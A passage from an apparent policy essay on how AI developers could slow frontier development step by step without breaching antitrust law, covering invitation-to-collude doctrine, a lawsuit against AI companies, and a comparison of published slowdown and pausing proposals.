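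These are only allegations. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that even the plaintiffs don't object to companies that slow down individually. A developer following GRIT would therefore want to be able to show that it had its own reasons for each step and would have taken it anyway.

Developers would also have to do without the private talks that were common in the Cold War. Bunn and Holloway found that when the two sides cooperated, they had usually discussed it before either acted. Such talks between companies could become evidence of a conspiracy. The *Buist* complaint already cites a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

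An invitation to collude can break the law even if nobody accepts it. Section 5 of the FTC Act, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is a separate ban on unfair methods of competition. A legal summary on Mondaq defines an invitation to collude as a request that a rival raise prices, reduce output or otherwise coordinate. Crowell & Moring's *Solicitations to Collude Are the Worst Type of Invitation* explains that the FTC extended this doctrine to public communications in its cases against Valassis and U-Haul. Valassis sold advertising inserts for newspapers. It had traditionally held half of the market but had lost some of that share. According to Jones Day (2015), the FTC alleged that Valassis had invited its only significant competitor to collude.

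An AI developer that publicly invites its rivals to delay their models by two weeks is asking them to reduce output. Saying "If you delay by two weeks, we will delay by four" is even more dangerous, because a rival can accept the offer just by delaying. Anthropic came close to making such an offer in June when it said, as Felstead recounts, that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

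The sample announcement is safer because the developer acts whatever others do, asks nobody to delay anything, and restores a product feature instead of holding a product back. The invitation remains its weak point. Van Bael & Bellis' *'Invitations To Collude' Targeted By US And EU Enforcement* quotes the view that it is unclear which communications count as unlawful invitations. Jones Day describes a settlement that barred a company from discussing customers and prices with competitors but let it give information to the public through websites and advertising, an exception that protects only that company.

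A cautious developer could announce its steps without inviting rivals to respond. The laboratory evidence favours announcing steps, and none of the experiments isolated the effect of inviting a response. The rule for enlarging steps is harder to fix. Rivals need to know that the developer will answer their restraint with more of its own, but publishing a schedule of rewards for their delays more or less amounts to making them an offer.

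Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an advance opinion, but according to Just Security, this often takes months, and the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration are no longer in force. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a special exemption for AI safety but saw value in official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

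An antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for one. The term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions.

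A legal floor would solve much of this. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop at a given level of danger, they would be obeying the law instead of conspiring. Asking for such a law is also fairly safe. The *Buist* plaintiffs don't mind companies seeking regulation or even an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In the three-developer example, A and B could therefore each campaign for a legal floor while continuing their delays.

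### Other proposals for slowing down

Several published proposals would slow AI development in stages or in response to rivals. A developer could borrow from them, though none of them is GRIT.

| Proposal | What slows down | How the restraint changes | If a rival defects | Does it need an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* | Releases of frontier models | The gap grows by two weeks per release, up to 12 or 24 weeks | Everyone can shorten the gaps again | Yes |
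| Amodei's waiting period | Use of new models to improve later ones | 14 days at Anthropic now, 60 to 90 by law, and more if an agency decides | The government would enforce the law | No, but rivals are bound only by a law |
| Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing | Work on models that fail a danger test | It starts with a failed test and ends when the danger is under control | It depends on the version | Not in the voluntary version |
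| Lifland's pause | AI research and development | It starts in full and leads to negotiations with China | Resume as slowly as possible without losing | Not for the pause, but for what follows |

The LessWrong post comes closest to GRIT, because its steps are small, grow gradually and are easy to see. They would also take a long time. The post puts the usual gap between frontier releases at four to six weeks. A developer that starts from six weeks and adds two with each release would reach a 12-week gap after three releases and 30 weeks. Reaching a 24-week gap would take nine releases and 144 weeks, or almost three years.

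According to the post, the scheme would look like a safety measure instead of a cartel if companies used the extra time for safety tests. Felstead's analysis makes this less certain, because an agreed minimum gap between releases limits output however the companies use the time. A developer could instead lengthen its own gap once, without an agreement, and wait to see what its rivals do.

Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause work in response to danger rather than to what rivals do. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and others pause work on similar models. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement between companies, but still risky, because one company's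 failed test would hold back another company's product.

Lifland supports Amodei's waiting period but would make it longer. Amodei also suggests blocking models that become more capable without becoming safer, but Lifland would rather cap the computing that companies use for AI research. A cap would suit GRIT in one respect, because a developer could lower its own cap in small steps, though an auditor might not be able to confirm every step.
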